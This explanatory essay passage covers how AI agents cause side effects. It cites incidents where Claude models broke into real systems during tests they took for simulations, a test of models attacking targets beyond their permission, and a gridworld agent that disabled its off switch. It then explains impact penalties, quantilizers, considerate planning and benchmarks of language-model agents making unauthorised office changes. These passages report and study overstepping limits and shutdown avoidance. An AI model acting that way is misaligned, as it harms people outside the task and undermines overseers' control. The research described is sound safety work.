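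The strongest reason not to dismiss simulations is that an agent can wrongly believe it is in one. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar incidents during tests of models from Meta and Google.

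The models were given a task within a test, but they harmed people outside it. Believing that nothing is real might excuse a false quote in Vending-Bench, but here that belief was part of the problem. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do damage when it wrongly thinks they aren't.

OpenAI has since built a test for this kind of failure. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. As with the vending machine, the difference came from the model. A score of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone, because a model that overstepped 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent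 attempts without overstepping.

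## Can a short added rule keep side effects small?

Designers could try to list everything an agent must leave alone, but the list might never end. A general rule would be much shorter. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* challenges planning researchers to build systems that can follow the instruction "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". The wording is the same for every task, but whether this rule makes a goal safe depends on how much information an agent needs to work out what counts as a side effect.

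### Asking for less

"Make 100 paperclips" is about as short as "make as many paperclips as possible", but it requires far less. An agent that has made 100 paperclips needs no more steel or factories, so a bounded goal seems like an easy way to prevent side effects.

The difficulty is that the agent can never be completely certain it has succeeded. Suppose it maximises the probability that at least 100 paperclips exist. It makes 100 and counts them, but each count has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a shortfall. Two independent counts would both miss it only one time in a million, and three only one time in a billion. The agent could also make spares, install cameras and guard the building. Each precaution adds less certainty than the one before, but the goal gives no weight to anything else, so even a tiny gain is worth any amount of disruption. (The *BioBlue* experiments found a separate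 problem, that language models sometimes drift into maximising when told not to.)

Designers could also ask for less certainty, an approach known as *satisficing*. For example, they could tell the agent to accept any plan with a 99% chance of producing 100 paperclips. This removes the agent's reason to go to extremes, but it still allows extreme plans because they also meet the threshold. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a satisficing agent might even build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

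### Charging for change

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it disturbs its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total as

reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets the size of the penalty. They want an agent to walk around a vase to save it, but still to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette. A penalty allows both if it outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

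Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

The sum covers every state x, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x at all, and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the lamp robot is in a room with six squares:

| Left | Middle | Right |
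|---|---|---|
| Robot | Vase | Lamp |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

Going straight to the lamp takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going around takes four. The room has 11 possible states, because the robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and on any of six once it is broken. The robot can reach all 11 states until the vase breaks, and only six afterwards. Breaking the vase therefore adds a penalty of 5β/11, or about 0.45β, while the detour adds none because the robot can reverse every move. If each move also adds a penalty of one point, the total is 2 + 0.45β for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so the robot goes around whenever β is above 4.4.

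The rule doesn't mention vases, and it would protect a laptop in the same way. But it counts all states equally, which gives odd results when there are many things to break. In a large room full of vases, breaking one halves the number of states the robot can reach, and breaking another halves it again, so the penalty for breaking the tenth is less than 0.001β. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but then people have to supply the weights.

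*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. The reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on another goal, i, if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent uses these auxiliary goals only to check how much each action would change its ability to achieve them.

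Suppose the lamp robot has two auxiliary goals, "keep the vase intact" and "be in the bottom-left corner". Each goal gives one point per step while it is met, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before.

| First move | Vase goal | Corner goal | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 10.9 / 19 = 0.57 |
| Down, to go around it | 10 | 10 | 1 / 19 = 0.05 |

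The penalties total 0.67λ for the direct route and 0.19λ for the detour. If the robot loses 0.1 points per move, it takes the detour when λ is above about 0.42.

One of these auxiliary goals names the vase, which makes the example too easy. Turner and colleagues used goals that gave every state a random score, and about five were enough in one of their test grids. The lamp room suggests why so few can work. The vase is intact in five of the room's 11 states, so a random goal has a 5/11 chance of giving its highest score to one of them. With five random goals, there is a 95% chance that at least one does, and breaking the vase would put that goal's best state out of reach.

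The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters if someone is about to switch the agent off, because disabling the switch would let the agent keep its ability to achieve almost everything, which is a gain compared with being switched off. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, their agent disabled the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

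### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice can make an agent behave badly.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | In a conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt. |
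| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase hasn't broken yet. |

In the middle case, the agent undoes the effect its designers wanted. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with the vase intact counts as a deviation and is penalized. The agent can end the penalties by letting the vase break.

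The rule can avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, because it then penalises each change only once. To catch delayed effects, the agent can also predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps. With this correction, attainable utility preservation avoided the side effects in all five of Turner and colleagues' small grids. The original version of relative reachability failed in two, which Turner and colleagues attribute mainly to its baseline and to the fact that it penalises only losses.

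But doing nothing is sometimes a bad baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it only works for driving.

### From small grids to SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond tiny grids. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, which has billions of states and is based on Conway's Game of Life, a game where cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Its side-effect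 score measures how much it disturbs green patterns, which do not affect its reward.

The researchers used only one auxiliary goal, which nobody designed to protect green patterns. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

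| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These results were promising for a rule that contains no reference to green cells, but they were uneven. The researchers also tested the agents in the same environments used for training. When Turner and colleagues based the auxiliary goal on a random combination of pixels instead of the compressed view, the penalty made no difference to side effects in the removal task. They were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one. When they made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving.

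### Choosing from the top 10%

Impact penalties discourage large changes to the environment. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, instead limits how hard an agent searches for the best action. It starts with a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by their score on the goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top 10% if q = 0.1), and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to D.

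No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D,

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Suppose one human plan in a million would cause $10 million of damage and the rest would cause none. The expected harm from copying people is $10 per plan. If the disastrous plan scores highly on the goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in 100,000, for an expected harm of $100. With q = 0.01, the figure is $1,000. A maximiser would choose the disastrous plan every time if it had the highest score, and the harm would be $10 million.

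The same limit helps in the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million disastrous policy scored highest on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would almost always choose a good policy and average about 0.80, avoiding the collapse that came with high optimisation pressure.

Choosing from the top 10% takes only about 3.3 bits of selection (log₂ 10). Nearly all the information about how to act safely is in the base distribution, which someone has to supply. If ordinary human plans are dangerous in the agent's situation, a limit of ten times their expected harm may be far too high.

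The limit also weakens over a series of choices. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as under D. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), a quantilizer can guarantee good performance if its goal leaves out harms, but not if the goal can also leave out unlimited benefits. The people it learns from may do harm that those benefits outweigh, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones.

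Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car had to drive out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximise reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising agent in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

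### Leaving room for others

An agent can preserve its own options while taking away someone else's. If a tall robot puts a screwdriver on a high shelf, the robot can still use it, but a shorter person can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) therefore develops planners that account for what other agents will be able to do afterwards. *Be Considerate* (2021) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning.

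In one example, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

To find a considerate plan, the planner first reaches the truck's goal. Then, for each goal on a list of things the animals might want, it must either find a way for the animal to achieve it or take a fixed penalty. The overall plan with the lowest total penalty blocks the fewest goals. Other versions minimise the number of facts that change or the number of the animals' existing plans that no longer work.

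| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' plans broken | Animals' goals blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 21 seconds |
| Broken plans | – | 1 | – | 7 seconds |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 39 seconds |

The shortest of these rules, "Change as few facts as possible," led the truck to change four fewer facts, but it didn't help the animals at all because those facts didn't affect them.

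In all the problems Klassen and colleagues tried, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. When they tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time needed to find a plan that changed the fewest facts rose from about 8 seconds to 213, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. They attribute much of this slowdown to their software, which writes out every possible action before it starts planning.

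The planner considers only what other agents can do immediately after it finishes, not while it is acting or in the longer run. It also needs a description of the world that includes the relevant facts. If the description leaves out whether the vase is broken, none of these rules will protect the vase.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language models can interpret terms like "broken vase", so designers can state a rule in words and leave the model to apply it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well this works on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models' instructions were to ask a question instead of guessing when a request was ambiguous. Even so, 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. On ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's email" when Alice had sent two with the same subject, they acted without asking 38.8% of the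 time.

Some of these changes look helpful. For example, when asked to reply to a client's complaint, four of the 11 models also commented on a linked support ticket. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates may overstate how often the best current agents make unauthorised changes.

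The researchers then tested three of the models on 115 of the riskier tasks with one of two added rules. The confirmation rule required the agent to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named or sending anything outside the organisation. The preview rule required it to list all its changes before making them.

| Model | Unauthorised changes: no added rule | With preview | With confirmation | Tasks completed: no added rule | With confirmation |
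|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

So a rule of a sentence or two can prevent more than half of the unauthorised changes. It also reduces task completion more than the table suggests, because the benchmark counts all 45 ambiguous tasks as completed whatever the agent does. The lost completions are all among the other 70 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 loses 19. Some of these failures would matter less in a real office, where the user could answer the agent's question.

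*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. The method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI overseers and adjusts the penalty according to how often the agent has recently done something undesirable. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. But someone still has to decide what the overseers look for and what counts as a violation.

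### Where the missing bits come from

Each of these rules is short only because it relies on information from somewhere else. The random goals in attainable utility preservation can protect a vase even though they contain no information about what people want. This works because the baseline treats the present state of the world as worth preserving, and people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that people have been avoiding it. This reliance on the present state also explains why the penalty doesn't distinguish good irreversible changes from bad ones.

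The lower bound on how many bits a safe objective needs applies to objectives that give each outcome a fixed score. An impact penalty instead compares each outcome with what would have happened otherwise in the agent's own environment, so the bound doesn't rule out a short added rule that keeps side effects small.

The agent's model of the world also has to supply information, such as which facts exist and which changes are hard to undo. Software agents get some of this information from labels on their tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a server label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are advisory, so an agent that relies on them is trusting whoever wrote them.

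The rest comes from the people who choose the auxiliary goals, the other agents to consider or the base distribution. In the office benchmark, the researchers had to write a list of authorised changes for every task. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them, so an agent could fully follow "avoid side effects" by one volunteer's standard while breaking it by another's.
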